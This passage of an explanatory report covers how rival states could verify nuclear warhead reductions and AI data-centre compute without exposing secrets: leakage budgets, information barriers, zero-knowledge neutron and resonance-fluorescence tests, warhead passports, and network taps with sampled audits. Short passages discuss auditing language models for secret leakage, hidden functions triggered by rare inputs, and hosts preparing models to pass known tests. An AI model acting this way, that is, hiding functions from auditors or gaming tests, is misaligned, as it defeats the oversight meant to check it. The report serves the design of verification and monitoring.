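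If an inspector takes home a 120-bit record, no future analysis can extract more than 120 bits from it. But the record may contain more than today's analysts know how to extract, and it can become far more revealing when combined with other information.

Simple totals can leak a secret when combined. Suppose the host reports that silos 1 to 500 contain 50 missiles, which doesn't reveal where any of them are. A year later, when no missile has moved, it reports that silos 1 to 499 contain 49. Subtracting one total from the other shows that silo 500 is full. Checking each report separately against a leakage budget would have missed this.

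Scrambled readings carry a similar risk. In Macdonald and Kemp's simulation, the secret numbers that the host added to the readings led the inspector to a wrong estimate. If a spy stole those numbers years later, the inspector's government could subtract them from its stored readings and recover the original measurements. Encrypted records could also be exposed later if someone stole the key or broke the cipher.

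The host cannot confirm that a rival has deleted every copy of a record, so it should plan for the rival to keep whatever leaves the site. This matters most for long-lived secrets such as warhead designs.

### Who sets the limit, and who checks it?

Only the host knows its secrets well enough to calculate what a check would reveal. If it showed the verifier the whole calculation, it would give some of those secrets away. A treaty could instead specify what both sides can see, such as the questions, the permitted answers, how often the verifier may ask and how long it may keep the data. Each host could then decide in private whether those terms would keep leaks within its own limit.

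States could also agree on the software. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without revealing anything else about the data. These methods don't limit what the result itself reveals, so both sides still have to examine what the program may report. Cankaya therefore proposes that the host and verifier use separate computers they each trust, and release the compared results only in a controlled way.

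Daley would have a technical body specify what each monitoring channel can reveal beyond whether a state is complying. The body would test how much leaks when a verifier repeats its questions or combines the answers with other data. Any limits on leakage could cover only the treaty's own channels, because they can't restrict what intelligence agencies learn from satellites or informants.

Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure that showed how to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. This is evidence that designers can test how much a system leaks. However, Daley cautions that the work does not show that a whole inspection system could reveal compliance without revealing other secrets when the adversary is a state. A state could combine results from many tasks, use intelligence from elsewhere and tamper with the equipment.

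According to *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit can disprove a claim of differential privacy by demonstrating an attack that succeeds more often than the claim allows, but it cannot prove the claim, because a stronger attack may always exist. A leakage benchmark measures only how much escaped in the cases tested. If a hidden function responds to one input in 2^40, a million random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it.

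*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between showing that a language model leaks a secret and certifying a limit on how likely it is to leak. An auditor can show a leak with a single prompt that makes the model disclose the secret, but to certify a limit, the auditor has to bound the probability of a leak for every prompt in an agreed set. A treaty could make certification easier by permitting only a few fixed questions, which would also make it harder for a spy to search for one that reveals the secret.

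Computer hardware can sign a statement of which program it ran. *Privacy Foundations* warns that such a statement does not show that the program enforced the right disclosure policy. Researchers have also demonstrated side channels between users who share multi-processor machines, which a review of the program alone would miss.

Some compliance questions have no agreed formula. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that assesses whether an employee is fit for work, which depends on a physician's judgement of confidential information. A treaty might likewise need experts to judge whether a laboratory had tested a dangerous AI model properly. An expert who has to see the evidence could also leak it, so the budget has to include what the expert learns.

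Daley proposes that auditors agree on the threats they will test for, disclose their funding, have others repeat their work and report how uncertain their results are. For the most sensitive tests, a panel that both states trusted could keep its methods secret and release only its conclusions. Each state would have to trust the panel with secrets it was unwilling to show the other. Daley acknowledges that without this trust the panel could not give the two states a shared assurance.

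## How can a warhead be checked without revealing its design?

Engineers have looked for ways to give inspectors the result of a warhead check without showing the evidence to anyone outside the host country's weapons programme. A panel of trusted experts is a poor way to do the check, because every expert would leave knowing something about how to build a warhead.

Past treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles, bombers and submarines. A treaty that cut the number of warheads would require checking the warheads themselves, because the host might destroy fakes and keep its weapons in a secret reserve. Vavrek and colleagues describe two kinds of fake. An *isotopic hoax* has the right shape but uses cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade. A *geometric hoax* uses the right material in a useless shape, such as rough slabs instead of a precisely made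 shell.

Radiation measurements can reveal whether an object has the wrong material or the wrong shape. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, the number of neutrons emitted helps show how much plutonium is present, and a beam of radiation passed through the object shows where its dense parts are. But a measurement good enough to rule out the wrong material or shape also reveals the right ones to the inspector.

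### Attributes and templates

An *information barrier* encloses the detector and its computer, keeps the raw readings inside, and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) describe it as layers of hardware, software and procedure, arranged so that no single fault releases a secret. They point out that a barrier that protects the host well also hides from the inspector any evidence that the host's declaration is true, so it has to let some harmless information out.

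Under the *attribute* approach, the two sides agree on properties that a warhead or component should have, and the machine reports whether each one passes a threshold. In 2000 American engineers demonstrated such a machine to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. It tested plutonium for six attributes:

| Attribute | Condition |
|---|---|
| Presence | The gamma rays characteristic of plutonium appear |
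| Isotopes | Less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 |
| Mass | At least 500 grams |
| Age | Older than 1 January 1997 |
| Form | Metal, not oxide |
| Symmetry | None of eight groups of detectors differs from the average by more than 15 per cent |

The designers could use 500 grams because the United States had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its arsenal contains at least that much. The barrier kept the exact mass hidden. But with a threshold this low, a host could remove most of the plutonium from a core of several kilograms and still pass the mass test with 501 grams. Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which diversions will escape detection. A higher threshold would catch more diversions but come closer to revealing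 the exact mass.

The *template* approach compares each item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The comparison can distinguish one type of warhead from another and detect missing plutonium, and the two sides don't have to define what counts as a warhead. But a match proves only that two objects are alike. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, observe that if all the items a host presented were identical, they could all be empty containers.

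The inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they can trust. They might arrive unannounced at a missile base and take one from a deployed missile, since a state that deployed fakes would weaken its own deterrent. A host that expected the visit could still have planted a few fakes. Marleau and colleagues suggest choosing several warheads at random from a large missile field and checking that they match, so that a cheating host would have to plant fakes in many missiles. Both sides would then have to guard the reference warhead against substitution for as long as the inspectors relied on it.

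### Who touches the machine last?

The host has to certify that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspector has to authenticate it, which means confirming that its lights show the true result. Either job is fairly easy alone. According to MacArthur and colleagues, doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the machine in private. The host may fear that the inspector would use that chance to add a recorder, and the inspector may fear that the host would use it to rig the lights.

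Usually one side builds the machine and the other has to be persuaded that it can be trusted. The IAEA builds most of the instruments for its own inspections and lets the host examine them. By contrast, the host designed, built and certified the Los Alamos machine. Inspectors often have very little chance to authenticate a machine that the host has built.

MacArthur and colleagues propose that engineers from both states design the machine together, using only components that both sides can fully examine. The host then certifies several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals.

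Suppose there are ten copies, the host has rigged some of them, and the inspector's laboratory always recognises a rigged one. The host succeeds only if the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a genuine one. Its best plan is to rig five, which works 28 per cent of the time. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host's best plan is to rig two, which works only 13 per cent of the time.

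Random choice helps the inspector more than the host, whose confidence still depends on examining every copy itself. Both sides must also prevent tampering between the selection and the measurement, inside a building the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues admit that engineers do not yet understand the practicalities well, and that the method could become cumbersome and expensive.

Testing the chosen machine on a known sample is difficult. A realistic sample would contain kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and would belong to the host. The inspector would struggle to put one in the machine without the host knowing which sample it was. An electronic generator could imitate a sample's signals, but it would not test the detectors.

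The inspector has most reason to examine the copy of the measuring machine that has just measured a warhead, but that copy's memory, or a component that nobody thought of as memory, might hold traces of the secret readings. The host will refuse to release the copy unless it is certain that the machine retains nothing. The inspector therefore has to take home a copy that has never measured a warhead, and designers want machines that hold no secrets once the power is off.

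Simple machines are easier for both sides to check because they have fewer places to hide a recorder or a switch. MacArthur and colleagues recommend separate modules, no unnecessary functions, and documents detailed enough for an outsider to build a copy. One research group has proposed storing the secret template on punched cards instead of in electronic memory, so that there is less hardware to authenticate.

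*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes another way, dividing the work between host and inspector. The host supplies the hardware that handles secret readings, and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side has its own unit for receiving the result. The host knows that its hardware contains no foreign transmitter, and the inspector knows what the program should do. Simmons showed that a signature can hide a message, so the host would still have to check that the program could not hide one in its results.

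### The joint trials

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, was a joint project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA to let the agency verify plutonium that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, inspectors would have checked three attributes behind an information barrier: the presence of plutonium, its isotopes and its mass.

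All three parties worked on the initial design of a machine called AVNG. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons institute, built and demonstrated it. The demonstration was in 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended amid political changes in both countries. The parties had also drafted a model legal agreement and discussed how to finance inspections. They never used the system routinely, and it covered plutonium from weapons, not complete warheads. MacArthur and colleagues regard AVNG as only a partial demonstration of joint development.

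The Los Alamos demonstration went further in one respect, because the machine measured a real nuclear weapon component while foreign visitors were present. The operators first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings visible, to show that the machine worked. They then switched it to secure mode and measured the component. Afterwards, the Russians chose one of the unclassified samples, and the operators measured it again, this time in secure mode. The operators also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

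This was good evidence that a host could use such a machine on a classified object in front of visitors, but weaker evidence that an inspector should believe the result. The visitors could look at the equipment and question the experts after the shutdown, but they had not built the equipment or chosen it from a set of copies. Researchers have since reported that nobody has successfully authenticated an information barrier, mainly because inspectors cannot trust the hardware and software enough.

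### The preloaded detector

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to do without the barrier by never recording the secret. In their first version, from 2012, the host loaded two sets of detectors with the same random numbers and placed one set behind the reference warhead and the other behind the item under inspection. Each result looked random, but the two results matched if the objects were the same.

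*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) developed the idea. In the later version, each result should look the same, even without a second one to compare it with. The Register (2014) explained the idea with marbles. The host puts a secret number of marbles in a cup and 100 minus that number in a bucket. The host then empties the cup into the bucket, and the inspector counts 100 marbles without learning how many were in the cup.

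For a warhead, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubble stays, so a tube can hold an earlier count without any electronics. The check runs as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a total, called N-max. It is the count that each detector would record if there were no object in the beam.
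2. In private, the host takes neutron pictures of its warheads. It then exposes each detector to just enough neutrons to fill the gap between the picture and N-max. This is the secret *preload*.
3. The host presents the reference warhead, the item under inspection and a covered set of preloaded detectors for each. The inspector chooses the viewing angle and the neutron energy, and decides at random which set goes behind which object.
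4. The host exposes both objects to the beam, and each side monitors the beam with its own instrument.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the objects match and the host was honest, every detector shows N-max, apart from random variation.
6. The inspector picks some of the used detectors. The host clears their bubbles with high pressure and exposes them again, to show that they work.

The next table gives invented numbers for three detectors and an N-max of 1,000. The fake has too little metal in the middle, so more neutrons get through there.

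| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons counted through a real warhead | 700 | 300 | 450 |
| Secret preload | 300 | 700 | 550 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons counted through the fake | 700 | 450 | 450 |
| Total for the fake | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

A cheating host could prepare a second preload of 300, 550 and 550, which would bring the fake's total to 1,000 everywhere. To guard against this, the inspector assigns the preloads to the objects at random. If each object happens to get the preload made for it, the host escapes detection. If the inspector swaps them, the fake shows 1,150 in the centre and the reference shows 850.

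A cheating host therefore has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3 per cent chance over five, provided that a mismatch always shows. The method works because the inspector chooses after the host has prepared everything. Marleau and colleagues judged this late choice one of the most valuable parts of the scheme, and thought it could strengthen other inspection methods.

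### Why the noise matters

Actual counts vary at random. With an average of 1,000, the typical variation is the square root of the average, about 32, so a real warhead might produce totals of 985, 1,020 and 1,007. The fake's excess of 150 is nearly five times the typical variation and would stand out. An excess of 30 would not, unless the inspector repeated the measurement.

The variation in the totals must not carry information either. If the host could preload exactly 300, 700 and 550 bubbles every time, all the variation would come from neutrons that had passed through the warhead. The totals would vary by about 26 on the left, where 700 got through, and by about 17 in the centre, where 300 did. An inspector with many measurements could recover the secret picture from these differences in spread, even though every average was 1,000.

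The host avoids this by preloading with radiation, whose counts vary in the same way as the warhead's. The variance of these counts, which is the square of their typical variation, equals their average. On the left, the preload contributes a variance of 300 and the warhead 700, and in the centre the preload contributes 700 and the warhead 300, so both total 1,000. The inspector could have produced the same list of numbers at home with a random number generator, so the list contains no information about the warhead. This reasoning applies the simulator argument from cryptography to a physical measurement.

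### How a mismatch gives secrets away

The design stays fully secret only if the preload matches the object. If a host presents a fake, the mismatch reveals how the fake differs from the real warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* describes this as a possible deterrent to cheating, but an honest host that causes a mismatch by mistake also reveals part of the secret.

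If the beam runs 10 per cent short on the real warhead in the table, the totals become 930, 970 and 955. The shortfalls of 70, 30 and 45 are exactly a tenth of the values in the secret picture. In one measurement, random variation would partly hide them. Over 25 measurements with the same error, the typical variation in the average falls to about 6, and the picture becomes visible. If the beam never came on, the inspector would read the whole preload at once.

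A detector slightly out of place causes a similar leak, because the edges of dense parts show up as too many counts on one side and too few on the other. Marleau and colleagues warn that even errors too small to fail any single test could add up if inspectors kept the counts. An inspector who could nudge a detector or shorten an exposure could use that to spy, so the protocol has the inspector act in full view of the host. The argument that the protocol keeps the design secret also depends on the inspector following the rules.

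The same weakness makes it hard to show that the equipment can reject a fake. Marleau and colleagues suggest letting the inspector supply an object that should fail. If the object were an empty box, the totals in the example would be 1,300, 1,700 and 1,550, and the inspector could subtract 1,000 from each to get the preload. They leave open how to report such a failure safely.

They also suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts them, so that the inspector could see that some total was wrong but not where. That would hide the image, though the sizes of the errors might still reveal something. Letting the host look first and withhold a bad result would protect the design better, but the inspector could no longer rely on the random choice.

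A flat result has one practical advantage over an information barrier. Since the used detectors hold no picture, the host might let the inspector take them away for testing. But neutrons make the detectors slightly radioactive, and by measuring that radioactivity the inspector might learn how much of the exposure came from the preload. The protocol assumes that the inspector cannot learn this.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later developed CONFIDANTE, a zero-knowledge method that needs no secret preload and lets inspectors take the measurement in real time, according to R&D World. A failed exposure therefore could not reveal a preload, though a mismatch might still show how two objects differ.

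### The 2016 test with metal cubes

The 2016 experiment tested the method on a row of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. The researchers put seven bubble detectors behind the cubes, which they irradiated from one direction with highly penetrating 14-MeV neutrons. They added up ten measurements of each arrangement, for an N-max of 1,191. Each measurement took about four minutes, so each arrangement needed roughly 40 minutes of beam time.

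Researchers compared one matching arrangement and four fakes with the reference. The last column gives the chance that a genuine item would have deviated from N-max at least as much as the tested one did.

| Arrangement | Chance for a genuine item |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47 per cent |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
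| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3 per cent |

The first three fakes clearly failed, but the result for the last was less clear. A test with a 5 per cent threshold would have rejected it, but would also reject one genuine warhead in 20. At a 1 per cent threshold, the fake would have passed. More measurements would distinguish it from a genuine warhead, but would take more time.

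The totals for the matching arrangement varied about as much as theory predicted, which fits the claim that they revealed nothing. However, random errors in the host's pictures of the reference carried over into the preloads. Over a long series of inspections, such errors could leak information, so a real host would need to take many more pictures first. The test also used some electronics, since the researchers photographed the bubbles and counted them with software. They checked the software's counts by eye on large prints.

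The paper's larger example has ten objects, one of them the reference. A host that presents nine fakes with nine matching preloads has a 1 in 10 chance that every preload lands behind the right kind of object. If the test misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second independent round would cut it to about 4 per cent.

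The experiment used no uranium or plutonium, so it did not resolve the method's original weakness against isotopic hoaxes. The researchers proposed adding other neutron energies but tested only one.

### Resonance fluorescence and the secret foil

The MIT method was designed to recognise isotopes. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed it in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. Vavrek and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the proposal, tested it in an experiment published in 2018.

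One method relies on *nuclear resonance fluorescence*, in which each isotope strongly absorbs gamma rays at a few exact energies and then re-emits them. A beam with a wide range of energies passes through the warhead, and the isotopes inside absorb part of it at their particular energies. The rest of the beam strikes a foil made of the same isotopes, and detectors measure the gamma rays the foil emits. Thick lead keeps the detectors from measuring the warhead directly.

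The host chooses the foil's thickness and keeps it secret. A weak glow could mean a lot of uranium in the warhead or only a little in the foil, so the inspector cannot work out the design from one reading. But if the foil stays the same, two identical warheads should produce the same glow. The two sides can keep the foil under joint custody to make sure nobody changes it.

The team represented a warhead with a 3-millimetre layer of depleted uranium between plastic sheets that imitated explosives. In the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. They also tested a version with twice as much metal. The table shows how much each object's uranium signal differed from the genuine object's, in units of the expected random error.

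| Object | Difference in uranium signal |
|---|---|
| Genuine object, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced by lead, first measurement | 7.9 |
| All uranium replaced by lead, second measurement | 9.8 |
| Double thickness, all uranium replaced | 10.7 |
| Double thickness, half the uranium replaced | 4.6 |

Each object took about an hour. With the alarm threshold set at 3, the method caught every fake and passed the genuine object. Vavrek and colleagues also mention a threshold of 5 for inspectors who want very few false alarms, but the half-lead fake would have passed at 5. The genuine object's score of 1.7 came mostly from changes in the beam between the two days, so a treaty would need a steadier machine or a fresh reference measurement each day.

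The spectra of uranium and lead were nearly the same except near the resonance energies. This suggests that an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed these fakes, which is a reason not to rely on a single neutron picture.

The weak point of the MIT method is still secrecy, because the inspector keeps spectra that contain several uranium-238 peaks. Each peak gives an equation linking the warhead and the foil, so with enough peaks the inspector might be able to solve for both. If the host added secret plates of the same materials to the warhead, the inspector could at best calculate the combined thickness of the warhead and plates, which would still give an upper limit for the warhead. The team left the plates out of the experiment to keep the beam strong, so the experiment tested detection of fakes much more than protection of secrets.

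The rest of the spectrum could also leak design information. Vavrek and colleagues saw little sign of this but called for a thorough analysis. They also suggested a very simple information barrier: electronics that would discard everything except one peak per isotope. The host and inspector would have to certify and authenticate it.

Real warheads have about three to eighteen times as much mass per unit area as the test objects, and the useful peaks from weapons-grade material are two to five times weaker, so a measurement with the same equipment would take far too long. The team calculated that a dedicated site with a beam 200 times stronger and 30 detectors instead of three would cost about $5 million. They estimated that it could check one view of a uranium warhead in 15 to 20 minutes, while the hardest plutonium design would take about five hours.

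### A passport for each warhead

A measurement at one site does not show where a warhead has been or whether the host has swapped it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a way to track warheads throughout their life cycle without disclosing their locations.

Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records. When the host moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it adds a record of the time, place, operation, components and staff. It sends the other state only a *commitment* (a short cryptographic fingerprint that locks in the record without revealing it) and a zero-knowledge proof that the new record follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. For example, the rules might require a certain rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard makes it take longer, the host has to declare an exception and explain it.

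At agreed intervals, the other state may pick some commitments and ask to see certain entries. The host reveals those entries and proves that they belong to the original record, so it cannot change the record later. Until then, the commitments do not show which records concern the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

The prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof on a rented cloud server, and the recipient could check it in about 25 milliseconds. In Perry's example of a large treaty, 10,000 updates a day would keep about 260 such servers running around the clock, which a nuclear power could afford.

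Opening one record can reveal what is in others. If the United States showed that a record concerned maintenance in Texas, Russia could infer that the warhead was already in Texas at the time of the previous record, since maintenance does not move it. Russia could also match the times of messages with satellite pictures. And because the host sends a message whenever something happens to a warhead, a sudden burst of messages could signal that the host was moving its weapons, even if nobody opened a record.

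The two states don't trust each other's cryptographic standards, so each fingerprint combines the outputs of an American and a Russian function. A host would have to break both to replace a record. This protects the verifier against a cheating host better than it protects the host against spying, since a hidden flaw in either function might expose part of the record. The proofs also depend on parameters that the states generate from random numbers at the start. Anyone who secretly kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the states would have to generate the parameters jointly.

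More importantly, mathematics cannot show that a record is true, so a host could invent a warhead or leave one out. Perry argues that keeping false records is dangerous for the host because it could lose track of a weapon and foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies. These risks are reasons to expect fairly accurate records, but a state determined to hide a few warheads might accept them. Perry acknowledges that the system would have to work alongside inspections.

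### How close are these methods to use?

| Method | Most realistic test so far | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes behind an information barrier | A real weapon component at Los Alamos | A machine that inspectors can authenticate |
| Preloaded neutron detectors | Aluminium and steel cubes | Tests on nuclear materials, with tight control of alignment and dose |
| Resonance fluorescence | Thin plates of depleted uranium | A stronger beam and a full study of leakage |
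| Warhead passports | Software with invented records | Links to real databases and physical checks |

Attribute machines are the closest to use because engineers have already run one on a classified component. They would suit a modest agreement on plutonium from dismantled weapons better than a treaty that gave the host a strong reason to build good fakes. The two physical methods offer stronger checks but have only been demonstrated in the laboratory, and both need a reference warhead that the inspectors trust. The passport software was demonstrated to the US State Department in 2023, using records made as realistic as unclassified sources allowed.

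Macdonald and Kemp's measure of leakage could help a host compare these methods. In 2018, they wrote that fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Mayhew and colleagues reported in April 2026 on a workshop where verifying the warheads themselves was still the subject of a tabletop exercise.

University researchers have no access to real warheads or classified designs, so they cannot take the next step alone. Vavrek and colleagues want American and perhaps Russian weapons laboratories to test the methods and consider combining several of them.

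## How could rival states check each other's AI computing without exposing it?

A warhead stays the same from one day to the next, so inspectors can learn what they need from a few measurements. The chips in an AI data centre may train a model in the morning and run one for customers in the afternoon, and they look the same while doing either. Verifying a treaty on AI would require evidence of what the chips compute, and much of that evidence consists of the host's secrets.

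### What the verifier needs and what the host could lose

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four claims to check:

1. The host trained its declared models and produced their outputs in the way it describes.
2. Those models and outputs obey the agreed rules.
3. The host's known data centres do no other large-scale work.
4. The host has no hidden data centres.

"Large-scale" means thousands of advanced chips working for several months. A cheating host will falsify whichever claim the verifier checks least well, so strong evidence for three of the claims is of little use without evidence for the fourth. Satellites, intelligence agencies and tracking of chips from the factory onwards can help find hidden data centres. Checking the other three claims requires evidence from inside data centres.

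Cankaya argues that totals, such as the amount of computation used in a training run, would not be enough for a verifier. If a treaty allowed only approved models and banned their use in covert influence campaigns, a host could run an approved model for such a campaign and the totals would look normal. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. This kind of evidence puts the host's secrets at the greatest risk, because someone or something has to examine the model's weights and its users' messages.

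Human inspectors pose less of a spying risk in a data centre than in a missile factory. Harack and colleagues point out that a person walking through sees the layout, equipment and cabling, which is roughly what the inspector came to check. But there are millions of AI chips, so people can inspect the hardware thoroughly once and return only occasionally. Instruments and computers would have to do the routine checks, and they can read information that a visitor cannot see. Baker and colleagues warn that these devices could also hide functions for sabotage, and suggest keeping them off the internet so that the verifier could not easily send a command to many of them at once.

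Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, which would make future inspections easier to accept.

### Three ways to keep the evidence confidential

*Confidential computing* uses security features built into commercial chips. The host and the verifier each supply encrypted data, which the chip decrypts only for a program that both have examined. A digital signature then confirms that this program produced the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

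Both sides have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. China already suspects hidden functions in Nvidia's chips, and American inspectors would have similar doubts about Huawei's. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Honest manufacturers also make mistakes. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion.

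The states could also leave the AI chips alone and attach simpler monitoring devices that both sides have checked. They would agree on one open design and take apart random samples, as MacArthur and colleagues proposed for warhead detectors. They would also oversee manufacturing, and could produce the devices together in an older factory because the devices don't require the most advanced technology. Harack and colleagues also suggest paying outsiders to find flaws. Each side would still have to trust that its own engineers had found anything hidden in the devices, and the long effort to build an information barrier for warheads shows how hard that is.

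An *isolated cluster* protects the place where the analysis happens. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and runs the computers, while the host controls the room around them. The host blocks wires and radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much data goes out. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and inspect. Confidential computing or network monitoring devices would produce commitments to the host's records, and the neutral centre would later check the records themselves.

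| Option | What the host must trust | What the verifier must trust | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip reveals only the agreed result | The chip runs the agreed program and reports truthfully | Few rivals would trust the same chip maker |
| Jointly checked devices | Its engineers have found every hidden function | The host has not altered the devices since the check | There may be millions of devices to make and install |
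| Isolated cluster | Nothing else leaves the room | The host has not tampered with the computers | The verifier's machines handle the host's secrets directly |

Baker and colleagues consider using an isolated cluster to run an AI system as the auditor. The AI could follow up a suspicious finding as a human auditor would, which a fixed test cannot do. The host could then have the AI's memory wiped so that, unlike a human inspector, it would not remember any secrets it had seen. This would work only if AI auditors prove reliable enough.

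The choice of tests also creates mistrust. Harack and colleagues want the verifier to keep some test data secret, because a host that had seen the data could prepare a model to pass. But then the host cannot tell whether a test measures compliance or searches for something else. They propose checking that each test does what its owner claims, but concede that these checks may never be perfect.

### One request through Cankaya's system

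Cankaya's 2026 proposal separates collecting evidence from judging it. Devices called *taps* on the network cables produce commitments to all the traffic that passes. An isolated facility on the host's site later examines a small random sample of it.

Suppose that a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request is invented, but the steps are Cankaya's:

1. The request enters a group of a few hundred AI chips through a cable with a tap on it, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap does not recognise either one. It handles a single stream of data that also contains staff logins, file transfers and other customers' messages.
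2. The tap calculates a commitment for each piece of the stream and sends out only the commitments. It does not attach the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message. The host and the verifier each note when a commitment arrives.
3. The host calculates the same commitments from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap has sent nothing extra. It stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and keeps a list of which pieces belong to which request.
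4. Months later, the verifier picks some commitments at random, and one of them covers the contract summary. The verifier sends its choice into the isolated facility over a one-way link.
5. The host gives the facility the matching traffic and the technical details of how its chips produced the answer.
6. The facility contains at least three computers from different suppliers. The host trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each computer checks the traffic against the commitment, then runs the model again to see whether it produces the same summary.
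7. Each computer applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was permitted.
8. If the computers agree, the facility releases the verdict to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the release may contain only the commitments that the verifier picked. After a violation, it can point to the commitments for the suspicious data.

The verifier does not learn what the contract said, or even that the request was about a contract. The customer's text and the model's weights never leave the host's site, even in encrypted form.

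The host fails the check if it cannot produce traffic that matches a commitment, but some other results are inconclusive. If the model gives a different answer when the computers rerun it, the host may have lied about the work or there may be a technical fault. If the computers' results differ from each other, nothing leaves the facility and the two sides have to investigate.

Sampling keeps the number of opened records small. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and every check is reliable, a verifier who checks *n* records at random will find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation that affects one record in a thousand, however large the data centre is. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,000 of those requests would open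 about one in 5.7 million.

The same arithmetic means that the system would usually miss rare violations. One record in a thousand is 17 million requests a day in this example, and a single dangerous request would almost certainly go undetected. The system is therefore better suited to rules about what a data centre mostly does than to rules that a single use could break.

The host has to commit to its records before the verifier picks a sample, and often before anyone has written the test. Keeping the test secret therefore matters less, because seeing it would not help a cheating host change traffic it had already committed to. In Cankaya's design, the facility can check that both sides have signed a test program before running it, so the host could refuse to sign one that would reveal too much. However, the host would have to keep sensitive records for as long as the treaty required, and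 face questions that nobody had thought of when it signed the treaty.

As with warhead passports, the number of messages can reveal activity, in this case how busy the data centre is. The host could hide this by adding meaningless commitments to keep the flow steady. Cankaya also lets the host label its commitments, for instance as chatbot answers or file downloads. Labels help the verifier choose useful samples, but also give it a rough picture of the host's business.

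### How the design avoids a shared chip

In a warhead check, each side wants to be the last to examine the measuring machine. Cankaya avoids this dispute by letting each side rely on its own computers and compare the results. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones without computing logic, such as optical fibres and enclosures.

A fibre splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, so that light entering one comes out of both. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory. When the verifier's tap sends a commitment, a splitter gives the host a copy of the signal. The host compares the copy with its own calculation and notices any extra or altered bits.

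The light could still carry a hidden message in its exact wavelength or in the timing of its pulses. The host therefore passes the signal through its own equipment, which turns the light into an electrical signal and sends the bits out again as new light. The equipment can send them in batches or at random intervals. This process preserves the bits but removes variations in the original light and its timing.

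This gives the host a chance to alter the commitments, so another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with what it originally sent. Each side can then detect tampering by the other without trusting the other's electronics.

One-way links control what enters the facility. On the link that carries the verifier's choices, the sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no light source. The host also uses splitters to watch for light travelling in the wrong direction.

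Rerunning a large AI model requires fast commercial chips that neither side may trust. Cankaya would have each side control these chips with a small, simple computer of its own. The simple computer gives the chips the customer's request but withholds the answer the host recorded, so a corrupted chip cannot fake a matching one. The simple computer then compares the chips' answer with the recorded one.

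The comparisons protect both sides only if the computers do not share a weakness. Cankaya wants them to have different components and little common software. But they also have to produce identical answers, and AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. The host would have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. The other computers could then imitate that order.

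### How a deliberate fault leaks information

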